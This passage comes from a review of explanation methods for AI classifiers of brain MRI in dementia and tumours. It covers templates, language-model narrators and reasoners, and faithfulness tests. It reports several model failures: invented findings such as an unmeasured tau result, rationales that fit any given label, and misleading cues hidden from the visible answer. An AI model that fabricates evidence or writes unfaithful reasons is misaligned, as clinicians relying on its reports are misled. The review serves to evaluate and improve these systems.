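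Fixed rules can still allow some flexibility, and an early description of the framework by Singh and colleagues mentions adjustable detail, with explanations that focus on specific regions or lobes. That version combined the classifier's results with volume only, and thickness was added later. Requiring regions to pass another measure can only shorten the list, so it can remove a finding from a patient's report even if the patient hasn't changed.

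### Hand-picked thresholds and missing uncertainty

People chose the thresholds, and different thresholds would give different reports. A cut-off of 2 standard deviations is a common convention. Singh and colleagues say they derived the boundaries for "mild", "moderate" and "strong" from the w-scores in their own dataset. They do not report comparing these words with radiologists' gradings or with patients' later decline. "Moderate" therefore describes a position on their scale and may not match what a radiologist means by moderate atrophy.

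The text can also change from one scan to the next. Suppose repeated scans of the same person give thickness scores with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the true score is −2.1, about 37% of the scans will give a score that doesn't pass the cutoff, and the region will be missing from the text. Two scans of a patient a week apart could therefore produce different explanations even if the brain hasn't changed. In the ontology paper, Singh and colleagues warn that w-scores vary a great deal in single patients and that radiologists need to refer back to the scan, but the template doesn't include this warning.

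The rule also does not include how certain the classifier is, so a patient with a 55% likelihood of Alzheimer's disease and a patient with a 99% likelihood could receive the same sentences. Dyrba reports that when the project's prototypes were tested with data from ten patients at a memory clinic, patients aged 60 to 70 more often received a likelihood between 30% and 70%, which Dyrba describes as undecided. Ten patients are too few to measure the size of this effect, but they show that undecided results occur in practice. Singh and colleagues plan to work on estimating confidence for both the classifier and the explanations.

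### The regions the rule leaves out

The most serious cost concerns regions that matter to the classifier but look healthy. A simplified table shows the four possibilities.

| Relevance | Volume and thickness | In the text? | What the region could tell a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | Yes | The classifier's result and the atrophy point to the same place |
| Abnormal | Normal | No | The classifier may be relying on something other than atrophy |
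| Normal | Abnormal | No | There is atrophy that the classifier may have ignored |
| Normal | Normal | No | Nothing unusual |

A shortcut would be most likely to show up in the second row. If a classifier relies on a scanner artefact or on the patient's sex, some of its relevance will probably fall on tissue of normal size and thickness. The rule deletes these regions and keeps the ones a neurologist would expect to see, so the text leaves out more of the classifier's reasons when it relies more on shortcuts.

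Singh and colleagues justify the rule by treating volume and thickness as a stand-in for the truth about each patient, against which they can check the relevance map. High relevance in healthy-looking tissue may also be an artefact of the attribution method, and reporting it could needlessly distract a doctor. The rule is sensible for summarising a patient's atrophy, but it makes the reports misleading as evidence about the classifier, because it guarantees that high relevance coincides with abnormal tissue in every region named. A doctor who read fifty such reports would see this agreement in all of them, even if the classifier relied mostly on something else.

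Some faults have no anatomical name. The networks that Tinauer and colleagues trained relied on the outline of the brain, which runs through dozens of regions and has no entry in the ontology. The bright band in the scan of the invented 72-year-old has no entry either. A template restricted to anatomical terms can't include them, however high their relevance.

Achara and colleagues looked for shortcuts without such a filter. They trained one Alzheimer's classifier on ordinary data, another on data in which diagnosis and sex were linked, and a third network to recognise sex. They then ranked brain regions by average relevance in each network, whether or not the regions had shrunk. The regions that rose in the ranking after biased training tended to be those that mattered for recognising sex, with rank correlations between 0.59 and 0.85 across two network designs and two biased datasets. Part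 of this correlation arises because both comparisons use the same baseline ranking. A permutation test that allowed for this found a significant correlation in only two of the four cases.

Singh and colleagues' rule could hide this kind of shortcut in two ways. The w-score adjusts for sex, so a region whose size differs between men and women can have a normal volume score, and the rule will drop it. The regression also adjusts relevance for sex, so the region's relevance may not look unusual either.

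The filter can also miss an error when the same cause affects both relevance and cortical thickness. Scanner differences affect cortical thickness, as Rahbar notes, and a classifier can learn to recognise them, so relevance and thickness could both be abnormal in the same region. The text would then present an effect of the scanner as a finding about the patient.

The program already has the scores, so it could partly fix this by adding a second list of regions that scored high but look healthy. An entry might read, "The classifier also gave unusual weight to the right occipital lobe, where volume and thickness are normal." The program could also report when no region passed, which would be a useful warning beside an output of "Alzheimer's disease". The second list would make the text longer and include some false alarms. It would also help developers more than a doctor with one patient,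 because Achara and colleagues initially struggled to find common patterns in their maps and detected the shortcuts only by comparing rankings across many people. A developer could count how often each healthy-looking region appeared on the list and investigate those that appeared too often.

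## Writing the explanation with a language model

A language model can relate a finding, such as a small gyrus, to a patient's symptoms or reword it for the patient's family, whereas a template can only report it. The model is trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next word, and it writes by making that prediction repeatedly. Because the training text includes a good deal of medicine, the model can add medical knowledge that isn't in the patient's data. But unlike a template with fixed rules, it can produce different text from the same scores, and that text can include findings that no software measured.

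How these errors arise depends on the language model's job. Developers have used three arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the language model receives | What it writes | What makes the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrator | The classifier's prediction and the features that mattered most | An explanation of the prediction | The classifier |
| Reasoner | Measurements from the scan, as text | Reasons and a diagnosis | The language model |
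| Joint model | The scan itself, usually with clinical data | Findings, reasons and a diagnosis | One network that includes the language model |

### Narrators

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *DiagnoLLM*, built a system that writes explanations of a classifier's Alzheimer's disease predictions. The classifier reads gene activity and clinical data such as blood fats, not scans, but the final writing step would work the same way for regional measurements. Integrated gradients scores each feature's contribution to the prediction by moving from a neutral input to the patient's actual values in small steps and adding up how much each feature changes the output.

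The language model then receives the predicted probability of Alzheimer's disease and the five most influential features, each with its value, contribution score and reference range. The prompt instructs the model to give a yes-or-no decision on whether the patient has the disease, a rationale based on the features, and recommended next steps. The system produces a technical version for clinicians and a plain one for patients.

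Asking the language model for a decision is risky, because the classifier has already made one and the two may disagree. Xu and colleagues also tested their language model, GPT-4o-mini, as a classifier. On 100 samples from people with Alzheimer's disease in which a genetic effect had a negative sign, it was right in 39%, compared with 89% for the neural network. It often treated the minus sign as evidence against the disease and ignored the figures showing how uncertain the effect was. A language model that makes this mistake when explaining the classifier's decision could write a fluent explanation that supports the opposite diagnosis.

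That did not happen in the 60 reports that three clinically trained experts rated, all of which matched the classifier's decision. But the reports gave much better advice than reasons. They were rated 94% for useful next steps and 77% for suitable tone, but only 45% for citing the key features and 17.5% for logically linking the evidence to the conclusion. One report for physicians gave only the patient's age as a reason, although other features had influenced the prediction more. A language model can therefore leave important facts out of a report even when they are in the prompt.

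The experts nevertheless accepted the classifier's decision in every report. The classifier was wrong in 12% of its test cases, so a random sample of 60 would contain about seven errors. Unless the sample contained no errors, the experts accepted some wrong decisions along with some very poor reasons.

In *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning*, Nguezet, Fute and colleagues (2026) classify MRI images of three types of brain tumour. Their best classifier was right 96% of the time. Grad-CAM++ then produces a coarse relevance map. The program keeps the brightest part of the map as a mask, lays it over a standard atlas of the brain, and calculates what percentage of the mask falls in each named region. It then gives a language model a structured file containing the predicted tumour type, the region names and the percentages. The program prompts the model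 to comment on whether the prediction is plausible, describe how the tumour might affect each region's functions, recommend next steps and cite sources.

The sample report supports the classifier's prediction of a meningioma, a tumour of the membranes around the brain, by describing highlighted areas "near the brain's surface and meninges". But the file format has no field for distance from the surface or contact with the membranes. The description may be true, but it also matches the textbook description of any meningioma. The language model had been asked for a judgement based on "the visual evidence", but it had no image to look at. If the classifier had wrongly predicted a different tumour, the language model could just as easily have written that the evidence fitted that one.

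A correctly copied number can also mislead. The report puts 64% of the tumour in the front part of the cingulate gyrus, a fold on the inner side of the brain, and warns of impulsivity and apathy. But the 64% refers to the mask, which shows where the classifier was sensitive and which the prompt calls the tumour. Nguezet and colleagues compared the masks with the true outlines using the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. The average was 0.384, so a mask the same size as the tumour would typically cover less than 40% of it. This score is optimistic because the researchers chose the brightness threshold for each image that best matched the true outline, which a hospital would not have for a new patient.

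The atlas causes another error for pituitary tumours, which make up 40% of the images. It has no label for the pituitary gland, which hangs below the brain, so the report can only place these tumours in regions where they did not start.

None of this affected the scores for the text, which measured variety of vocabulary, ease of reading and how smoothly one sentence followed another, because a false report can do well on all three. The most readable reports from any of the three language models scored 18.85 for ease of reading, on a scale where Nguezet and colleagues give 60 to 70 as the standard for professional texts. No clinicians assessed the reports.

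### Separating data from background knowledge

The temporal gyrus of the invented patient shows how a narrator mixes different kinds of statement. An illustrative prompt might contain the following:

```
Classifier output: Alzheimer's disease, probability 0.86
Region: left middle temporal gyrus
Volume: 8.6 ml (expected 11.0 ml, w-score -2.67)
Cortical thickness: 2.45 mm (expected 2.80 mm, w-score -3.18)
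Relevance: w-score 3.40
Task: explain this result to a neurologist in five short sentences
```

The table breaks down an equally illustrative output.

| Sentence | Source |
|---|---|
| "The classifier's output is Alzheimer's disease, with a probability of 86%." | The data |
| "The left middle temporal gyrus is 22% smaller than expected, and its cortex is thin." | The data, plus a calculation |
| "This region helps people understand the meanings of words." | Medical background |
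| "It often shrinks in Alzheimer's disease." | Medical background |
| "Its atrophy led the classifier to this diagnosis." | Neither |

A simple program can check the first two sentences by comparing every number, brain region and side with those in the prompt. The side matters because writing "right" instead of "left" could lead a neurologist to suspect the behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia rather than one of the language forms.

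The two background sentences are true, but they would still be true if the prediction were wrong. They also leave out that the same gyrus can shrink in frontotemporal dementia. Sentences like these make a report sound well reasoned but don't help a doctor judge this particular prediction.

The last sentence sounds most like an explanation but has the least support. The relevance score doesn't show that the classifier responded to lost tissue. In the method of Singh and colleagues, it also doesn't show whether the gyrus made the predicted diagnosis more or less likely. A developer could reduce the problem by using a template to write the sentences about the patient and the language model only to write background, under a separate heading.

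### Reasoners

In a reasoner, the language model makes the diagnosis itself, so there is no separate classifier to misdescribe. *An Explainable Diagnostic Framework for Neurodegenerative Dementias via Reinforcement-Optimized LLM Reasoning* (Zamai, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoner whose first steps are much like those of Singh and colleagues. Software divides a T1-weighted scan into more than 130 structures and compares the volume of each with values from 2,944 healthy people to give it a deviation score, similar to a w-score. A program translates each score into one of seven grades, from severe atrophy to severe enlargement, and uses sentence templates to write a radiologist-style report.

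The language model receives this report, not the scan. It is prompted to act as a neurologist, reason at length, and then rank five possibilities: normal ageing, Alzheimer's disease, and the behavioural, nonfluent and semantic forms of frontotemporal dementia. The last two affect language. In the nonfluent form, speech becomes effortful, and in the semantic form, patients lose the meanings of words.

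Zamai and colleagues had no expert reasoning to train on, so they used a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization. For each report, the model writes six answers, and a program gives each one a reward of up to 2 points. One point is for the format, such as including a reasoning section and ranking all five possibilities and no others. The other is for putting the correct diagnosis first. The program then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

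advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose all six answers have the right format but only two have the right diagnosis. The rewards are 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, with an average of 1.33 and a standard deviation of 0.47. The two correct answers each have an advantage of about 1.41, and the other four each have about −0.71. Training makes answers like the first two more likely and answers like the others less likely. If all six are right, every advantage is zero, and the rewards for that report don't change the model.

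The reward doesn't depend on whether the reasons are true. An answer that falsely reports a shrunken hippocampus still gets the full 2 points if it ends with the right diagnosis. Sound reasoning should lead to correct diagnoses more often, so the reward may encourage it indirectly. However, this effect is weak because there are only five options and 160 of the 310 people in the training data were cognitively normal. A model could be right about half the time by always ranking normal ageing first. A separate penalty keeps the model close to its original way of writing. The researchers found that the text became incoherent without it.

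The best trained model performed about as well overall as two systems that give no reasons. One is a vision transformer, a neural network that reads the scan directly. The other is a support vector machine, a simpler classifier that uses the deviation scores. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of patients in a category that a system finds with how often it is right when it names that category.

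| Category (people in the test set) | Language model | Vision transformer | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitively normal (94) | 85.9 | 88.4 | 86.4 |
| Alzheimer's disease (44) | 53.3 | 72.5 | 69.7 |
| Frontotemporal, behavioural (22) | 73.2 | 62.5 | 73.9 |
| Frontotemporal, nonfluent (12) | 41.7 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| Frontotemporal, semantic (11) | 71.4 | 78.3 | 84.2 |
| Average | 65.1 | 62.8 | 62.9 |

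The language model's lead in the average comes entirely from the nonfluent form, which only 12 people in the test set had. Across the other four categories it averaged 71, compared with 75 for the vision transformer and 79 for the support vector machine. It was much worse at identifying Alzheimer's disease, the most common diagnosis. The support vector machine received the same volumes in numerical form, so the program may have lost some information when it turned the numbers into words.

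The explanation a doctor sees can also hide disagreement among the model's answers. For each scan, the system writes three differently worded reports and generates three answers to each. It takes the most common diagnosis among the nine answers and displays the reasoning from a randomly chosen answer that gave that diagnosis. If five answers give Alzheimer's disease and four give frontotemporal dementia, the doctor may read the same kind of confident argument as when all nine agree. It would be easy to show the vote as well, and the doctor would learn more about the model's uncertainty from it than from the argument.

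Zamai and colleagues describe the reasons as causally grounded because the model writes them before the diagnosis. This order lets the reasons shape the diagnosis but doesn't prove that they do. The researchers compared one generated report with a neuroradiologist's report on the same scan and found the same key signs of atrophy in both. They also examined examples of the model's reasoning, but did not measure how often its statements were true or test it with clinicians.

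In *AD-CARE* (Hou, Bi and colleagues, 2026), the language model checks which data are available for a patient and runs suitable tools, for example to measure atrophy or calculate genetic risk. It then combines the results with diagnostic guidelines and writes a report that lists the evidence for and against its diagnosis. The system was right in 84.9% of 10,303 cases from six cohorts. On the ADNI data, its accuracy stayed between 78.7% and 80.4% with eight different language models, although one of them, GPT-4o, scored only 69.7% on its own. The tools and guidelines seem to matter more than the choice of language model, which is reassuring because people can inspect the tools' results.

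### Joint models

*LoV3D* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) connects an image network directly to a language model. The system receives a T1-weighted scan, the patient's age and sex, a genetic risk factor, and the results of two clinical scales. The scales are the Mini-Mental State Examination and the Clinical Dementia Rating, which grades memory and everyday functioning. For a follow-up visit, it also receives labels for the patient's brain regions from the previous scan.

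The output is a structured file followed by a summary paragraph. The model first describes the image findings and how they relate to the clinical data. It then labels five regions as normal, mildly abnormal or severely abnormal, describes changes since the last visit, and chooses between cognitively normal, mild cognitive impairment and dementia. Separate software measures the same regions, but Jiang and colleagues use its measurements of the current scan only to train and test the model, not as input.

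In the last stage of training, the model writes four answers for each case, and a program called a verifier scores them. The verifier compares the region labels with the measurements and the diagnosis with the recorded one. It also looks for contradictions. An abnormal region must appear in the reasoning, for example, and a region can't go from severely shrunken to normal between visits, because lost brain tissue doesn't grow back. The best and worst answers form a pair, and a method called direct preference optimization adjusts the model to reduce this quantity:

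loss = −log σ( β × [ log( p(better) / p₀(better) ) − log( p(worse) / p₀(worse) ) ] )

Here p is the probability the model now gives to an answer, p₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. The loss falls as the better answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one. Training can therefore favor an answer with true findings over one with the same correct diagnosis but false findings. The reward used by Zamai and colleagues does not allow for this.

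On 479 test scans, the model's diagnosis was right 93.7% of the time, and it never confused dementia with normal cognition. Its region labels were right 82.6% of the time. For mild atrophy, where a doctor would most want help, accuracy was 67.1%. Jiang and colleagues report a hallucination rate below 1%, which evidently does not count every wrong region label.

Training with the verifier improved the wording far more than the findings. The accuracy of the region labels rose only from 81.6% to 82.6%, while the summary's similarity to a reference text, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.35 to 0.58. The training had one clear safety benefit, which was that the rate at which the model labelled normal regions as severely abnormal fell from 4.1% to 2.2%.

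Much of the diagnostic accuracy probably comes from the clinical data. A classifier with the same type of image network but no clinical data was right only 58.9% of the time. Doctors diagnose dementia partly from memory and functioning, which the Clinical Dementia Rating measures, so the rating nearly gives the model the diagnosis. Earlier labels may similarly help the model label regions, since 316 of the 479 scans were from follow-up visits, for which it could often score well by repeating the previous labels. A summary that begins with the hippocampus could make a neurologist think the model based its diagnosis mainly on the scan when it relied mainly on the test scores.

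*AD-Reasoning* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measured this more directly with a joint model that separates healthy people from those with cognitive impairment. The model was right 71.2% of the time with the scan alone, 88.8% with clinical data alone and 93.3% with both. With the scan alone, it recognised only 12% of the healthy people as healthy.

The same system shows how training can encourage invented findings. To create training examples, Chen and colleagues had another language model explain each patient's diagnosis. If its diagnosis was still wrong after two more attempts, they gave it the right answer and told it to correct its reasoning. In some training examples, the language model is therefore justifying a diagnosis it was given. A later stage rewards the model being trained for covering amyloid, total tau and phosphorylated tau, three markers of Alzheimer's disease.

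In Chen and colleagues' example, an 88-year-old woman had a raised total tau and a normal amyloid scan. The prompt included no result for phosphorylated tau, but the model's reasoning cites it as elevated. This is a serious error, because phosphorylated tau is more specific to Alzheimer's disease than total tau, which can also rise after other kinds of brain damage. One example can't prove that the reward caused the error, but giving points for mentioning a test encourages a model to mention it whether or not the patient had it.

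Joint models can also describe the same measurement differently. Suppose a patient's hippocampus is 1.6 standard deviations smaller than expected. Jiang and colleagues' thresholds would class this as "severe" atrophy and Chen and colleagues' as "moderate", while Singh and colleagues' template would leave the hippocampus out. If scores in healthy people follow a normal distribution, Jiang and colleagues' thresholds would label any given region as mildly shrunken in about 24% of healthy people and severely shrunken in about 7%. A doctor who reads "severe atrophy" without a number can't tell how unusual the finding is.

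Linking each sentence to its source can make a joint model easier to check. *EMAD* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) matches each sentence to an entry in the patient's data, such as a hippocampal volume, and then outlines the relevant structure on the scan. A doctor could then notice if no entry supports a claim about phosphorylated tau. However, the matching is based on similarity of meaning, so a false sentence can still be linked to an entry on the same subject.

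### Scoring the text and testing it on doctors

Developers often score generated text by how many words and phrases it shares with a reference text. Jiang and colleagues point out that this method is weak because "mild hippocampal atrophy" and "no hippocampal atrophy" share most of their words but have opposite meanings. The quality of the writing is also a poor guide to the quality of the diagnosis. *GRACE* (Khamitova, 2026) combined a language model with a network that represents the brain as a graph of connected regions, and found that fluent, high-quality reports did not always come with better predictions.

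Among these systems, only AD-CARE was tested by comparing doctors' diagnoses with and without it. Xu and colleagues asked experts to rate finished reports, which doesn't show whether the reports affect doctors' decisions. The evaluations of LoV3D, AD-Reasoning and the brain tumour system relied on accuracy and text scores.

Hou and colleagues had two neurologists and three radiologists each diagnose 100 cases with and without AD-CARE. Their accuracy rose by 6 to 11 percentage points, from 69–77% to 79–85%. The median time per case fell from 59 to 23 seconds, and the senior neurologist became about five times faster.

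These large gains don't show that the written reasons helped. The doctors may have found the evidence easier to assess once it was organised in the report. They may also have accepted the diagnosis, which would save time and bring their accuracy close to the system's own. Their 79–85% is close to the 84.9% that AD-CARE achieved across all its cohorts. The study would have needed a third condition, in which doctors saw the diagnosis without the report, and separate results for the cases AD-CARE got wrong to distinguish these possibilities.

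## Whether the text describes what the classifier did

Developers usually check an explanation by comparing it with what doctors know about the disease. If the relevance maps of an Alzheimer's classifier highlight the temporal lobes, the developers conclude that the classifier has learned the right pattern and that the maps show it. Leonardsen and colleagues made this comparison using a map of the regions that published studies link to Alzheimer's disease. Singh and colleagues used each patient's own brain volumes and thicknesses instead, because one fixed map can't fit every patient.

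This kind of agreement doesn't show that an explanation is faithful to the classifier, because the check compares the explanation only with the disease. In the invented case of the 72-year-old woman, a faithful map would fail the check because it would highlight the bright band at the edge of the scan, while a program that ignored the classifier and coloured every shrunken region would pass. The check is even weaker for template-based text, because the rule has already removed every region with normal tissue.

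A mismatch is more informative than a match. When the maps of Leonardsen and colleagues left out the hippocampus, the omission was worth investigating, but it couldn't show by itself whether the classifier, the map or the expectation was wrong.

### The clustering test

Singh and colleagues also tested whether regional scores group people by diagnosis. Their algorithm starts with each person as a separate group and keeps merging the two groups whose merger adds least to the variation within groups. They stopped at two groups and compared these with the recorded diagnoses, using the V-measure:

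V = 2 × h × c / (h + c)

Here h (homogeneity) is 1 if each group contains only one diagnosis, and c (completeness) is 1 if all people with the same diagnosis are in the same group. For relevance alone, h was 0.34 and c was 0.47, which gives a V-measure of 0.39. A second measure, the silhouette score, does not use the diagnoses. It runs from −1 to 1 and is high when people resemble their own group much more than the other one.

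| Scores used | V-measure | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Volume | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Thickness | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Volume and thickness | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| All three | 0.43 | 0.35 |

Adding volume and thickness scores to the relevance scores made the groups match the diagnoses slightly better but left them less distinct. The researchers took the better match as support for building explanations from all three kinds of score.

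The results provide little evidence about faithfulness. The classifier had learned from these same diagnoses, and the relevance values add up to one of its output scores, so relevance was bound to group people by diagnosis. A classifier that relied entirely on the bright band could do even better on this test if the band separated patients from healthy people. The researchers also used the same people's diagnoses to select the scores, and most of these people had probably been in the classifier's training data.

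The participant counts also have an unexplained discrepancy. The table of the two groups adds up to 3,402 people, but the study had 3,253. The table lists 1,115 people with mild cognitive impairment, compared with 817 in the sample, but fewer people than the sample in every other category.

The groups may still be useful for prognosis. People in the group with more atrophy lost 0.54 points a year on the Mini-Mental State Examination, compared with 0.02 in the other group. But a score can predict decline without showing how a classifier works. Singh and colleagues write that their framework "does not directly capture the entire decision-making process of the CNN".

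### Tests that involve the classifier

To test faithfulness, researchers have to change something and check whether the explanation and the prediction respond as they should. Four such tests suit written explanations.

| What the researchers change | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| They replace the classifier's learned weights with random numbers | The explanation changes substantially | The explanation stays much the same |
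| They erase the evidence named in the text, then restore it | The prediction changes, then changes back | The prediction stays the same |
| They plant a false cue that changes the prediction | The text mentions the cue | The text gives other reasons |
| They give the text generator the opposite label | The text points out that the findings don't fit | The text supports the new label just as well |

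The second test would expose the problem with the 72-year-old's explanation. The classifier would still output "Alzheimer's disease" if an image editor made the hippocampus in her scan a normal size, but the output would change if the editor removed the band.

No single test is enough to show that a text describes what the classifier did. An explanation can change when the classifier's weights change and still be wrong, and a text generator can mention a planted cue but miss a subtler one.

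### Randomising the weights

Researchers first used this test on saliency maps. A network with random weights has learned nothing about disease, so a map that looks the same after the weights are randomized must come mostly from the image.

Much of the template-based text would stay the same under this test, because the volumes and thicknesses don't depend on the classifier. The relevance scores and the list of regions that pass the rule would change. But only regions with abnormal tissue can pass the rule, so the text could still include a plausible sentence about a shrunken temporal lobe even if the network were random. Singh and colleagues do not report this test in their main text.

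The relevance maps need the test too, because the alpha-beta rule can produce maps that hardly depend on the upper layers, where the network combines its evidence into a decision. With β = 0, the rule divides each unit's relevance into positive shares. Suppose upper unit A passes 70% of its relevance to the first of two lower units and 30% to the second, while upper unit B passes on 40% and 60%. The first lower unit then receives 0.7 of the relevance if it all starts at A and 0.4 if it all starts at B. One layer has reduced the difference between the two starting points from 1 to 0.3, and five such layers would reduce it to 0.3⁵, or about 0.002.

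Real networks have many more units and different shares in every layer, and a β above 0 produces negative shares, which counteract this effect. A randomisation test would show how much of the effect remains.

### Erasing the evidence

Most recent results of this kind come from vision-language models, which are language models that accept images as well as text. The joint models for dementia are examples. *DrVD-Bench* (2025) tested two leading models of the time, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on CT scans. They scored 52% and 71% at diagnosis, but only 19% and 16% at detecting that a lesion had disappeared, which is worse than guessing.

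Newer models have the same weakness. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, tested nine frontier models, including Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. He used 219 images with lesions that experts had outlined, among them colonoscopy images, chest X-rays and brain MRI scans. Software painted over each lesion with plausible tissue. In a control version, it painted over a patch of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion intact. The question stayed the same, for example "Is there a polyp?" Gurram then calculated:

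evidence sensitivity gap = P(denies or refers | lesion erased) − P(denies or refers | control patch erased)

"Refers" means the model passes the case to a human. A model that always gives the same answer has a gap of 0, and a perfect model has a gap of 1.

The nine models answered correctly for 83% to 89% of the images that still contained the lesion. But they reported 41% to 62% of the erased lesions, and their gaps ranged from 0.27 to 0.47. Neither larger reasoning budgets nor prompts that urged caution solved the problem in the three models that Gurram retested.

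The control is essential because a model can avoid reporting erased lesions by denying nearly everything. An older open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reported 5.5% of the erased lesions but was right about only 14% of the images with a lesion. A model can also learn to treat any sign of editing as evidence that the lesion has gone. A small model that Gurram trained on erased lesions without control images denied 43% of intact lesions after an unfamiliar tool had edited another part of the image. Training with control images reduced this to between 16% and 23%.

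Erasing a lesion from an image can leave evidence of it behind. Two trainee doctors could not tell the edited images from the originals, yet they reported a finding in 55% of their readings of erased images. For brain MRI, they reported a finding in 8 of 14 readings of erased tumours and 2 of 14 readings of tumour-free scans. The patch painted over the tumour may not have covered all of it, or signs such as swelling may have remained around it, so a model's report of a tumour could still have been based on the image.

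The doctors' readings supported the erasures only in colonoscopy, where the frontier models together found 96% of the intact polyps and still reported 45% of the erased ones. This is the clearest evidence in the study that the wording of the question often determined the answer.

Gurram's own model, which he trained on edited images, still reported 1% of polyps after they were erased. When he tested restoration on an early version, it missed 20% of lesions with half of the lesion missing and 7% once he had put the original pixels back, so its answers depended on how much of the lesion was visible. But a model that uses the right evidence for one disease can still fail at another. The final model missed all 48 collapsed lungs in a new set of chest X-rays, probably because its first stage of training had included only four images of the condition.

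### Right answers without the expected evidence

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, used erasure to test which correct answers depended on the evidence experts had marked. They asked six open models 6,170 questions of the form "Is there evidence of [finding] in the image?" A correct answer counted as grounded if it changed when an image editor removed the finding from the marked area and stayed the same when the editor altered the rest of the image.

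Only 3.5% to 34% of right answers were grounded, depending on the model, the dataset and whether the model reasoned before answering. MedGemma, a family of models trained on medical data, usually did best.

The other right answers were not necessarily all guesses, because the model may have used real evidence outside the marked area, or the editor may have left traces of the finding. Every question was about a finding that was present, so a model that always answered yes would have been right every time without using the image.

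The researchers then tested 11 explanation methods on the 1,880 grounded answers that the models gave without reasoning. For each of these answers, they knew one area that the prediction depended on, which experts had marked with boxes. They scored each method by dividing the area shared by its boxes and the experts' boxes by the combined area of both. Layer-wise relevance propagation scored between 2% and 6% across the three datasets. It may do better in the convolutional networks used for dementia, which work differently from these models.

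The results for the models' own explanations are more relevant to written text. When Xiong and colleagues asked the models for the coordinates of their evidence, the overlap with the area experts had marked was 2% to 8%. When they asked for a description in words and had another program outline it, the overlap rose to 8% to 38%, partly because the outlines were large. In one dataset, the outlines covered 86% of the experts' area, but only 9% of the outlined area lay inside it. A phrase such as "the left lung" can therefore include the right evidence and still be too vague to check.

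As an alternative, the researchers built MedFocus, which chooses the region to name by experimenting on the patient's own image. It uses black rectangles to cover 11 parts of the chest and four left-right pairs of those parts, one part or pair at a time. It measures how much this lowers the probability of the model's original answer and reports the part or pair with the largest effect. If the probability never falls by more than about a quarter, it reports the whole image. Its overlap was between 15% and 54%, the best result in each of the three datasets.

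A dementia classifier would need a different version of this method. In a map of grey matter, a blank region looks like extreme atrophy, so blanking the hippocampus could make "Alzheimer's disease" more likely. The program would have to fill the region with tissue of normal volume, which requires a good tool for editing brain scans. Xiong and colleagues chose chest X-rays because they knew of no other type of medical image with both public expert markings and a public tool for editing single regions.

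### Testing the sentences as well as the answers

The erasure tests described so far concern answers, but they are also relevant to explanations. If a model reports a polyp after the polyp has been erased, its description of the polyp can't come from the image.

*Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) tests both parts together, using general models. An editor alters a feature that the explanation cites, and the model answers and explains again. Another language model then gives two marks of 0 or 1:

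faithfulness score = answer fits the change × explanation reflects the change

The product is 1 only if both marks are 1. The model fails if the answer changes but the explanation still cites the old feature. It also fails if the explanation describes the change but the answer stays the same, which suggests that the cited feature never affected the answer.

*Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) adapts the idea to medical text, phrase by phrase. A program finds the part of the image that seems to correspond to a phrase, disrupts it and has the model generate the text again. If a phrase about the hippocampus still appeared after the program disrupted the hippocampus in the image, a developer would have reason to suspect that the phrase came from the model's general knowledge of dementia. But the phrase might also remain because the program picked the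 wrong part of the image.

### Planting a false cue

This test reverses the approach by starting with a known influence. Researchers add a cue and check whether the explanation mentions it. They have to run each case with and without the cue and count only the cases where it changed the output, since an explanation has no reason to mention a cue that had no effect.

*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) applied the test to 1,153 written medical questions without images. The researchers added a misleading cue to the questions, either false clinical evidence or an assertion, without evidence, that a wrong answer was right. They looked for the cue in the model's reasoning trace, the working text it writes before answering, and in its visible response. The cue appeared far more often in the reasoning trace than in the response, which is normally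 all a doctor would see. The model also omitted assertions more often than false evidence, although a doctor would particularly want to know that it had been told what to conclude.

Image cues may be harder to detect from a written explanation than text cues. *Beyond What They Say* (2026) cites earlier work in which vision-language models mentioned subtle image cues less often than explicit text cues. In its own experiments on general models, a misleading text cue could make the models both acknowledge cues more often and make more errors, so a model can disclose a cue's influence and still be misled by it.

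Achara and colleagues trained Alzheimer's classifiers on brain scans from data that linked diagnosis with sex, which in effect planted a cue in the scans. Their rankings of brain regions only partly revealed this cue. The template's design means it would fail this test whenever the cue had no anatomical name.

### Forcing the opposite label

The last of the four tests is the easiest to run on a narrator, a language model that explains another program's prediction. Suppose we keep all the measurements in the prompt for the invented patient with the thin left middle temporal gyrus, but change the classifier's output from "Alzheimer's disease" to "cognitively normal". A good narrator would write that a gyrus 22% smaller than expected does not fit this output. A poor one might call the difference "within the range of individual variation", just as confidently as before. If a narrator can justify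 both labels equally well, its text doesn't help a doctor decide which is right.

The template's rule doesn't use the predicted label, so the text would be the same whatever label the classifier predicted. The text therefore can't justify a wrong label, but it also can't explain why the classifier chose one label over another.

The closest published evidence on medical images comes from *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025), which tested four models on Italian clinical questions. When the researchers changed the image but kept the question, the models sometimes gave the same answer and supported it with contradictory descriptions of the image. When a blank image replaced a heart tracing, several models confidently described made-up signs of a heart attack. The models seem to have produced the answer first and then findings to fit it. These examples don't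 show how often this happens, and newer models may do it less.

### Changing the reasons

Some systems write their reasons before their answer. Researchers can test these systems further by changing one reason and seeing whether the answer changes to match. They could use this test to check Zamai and colleagues' claim that their model's reasons are causally grounded.

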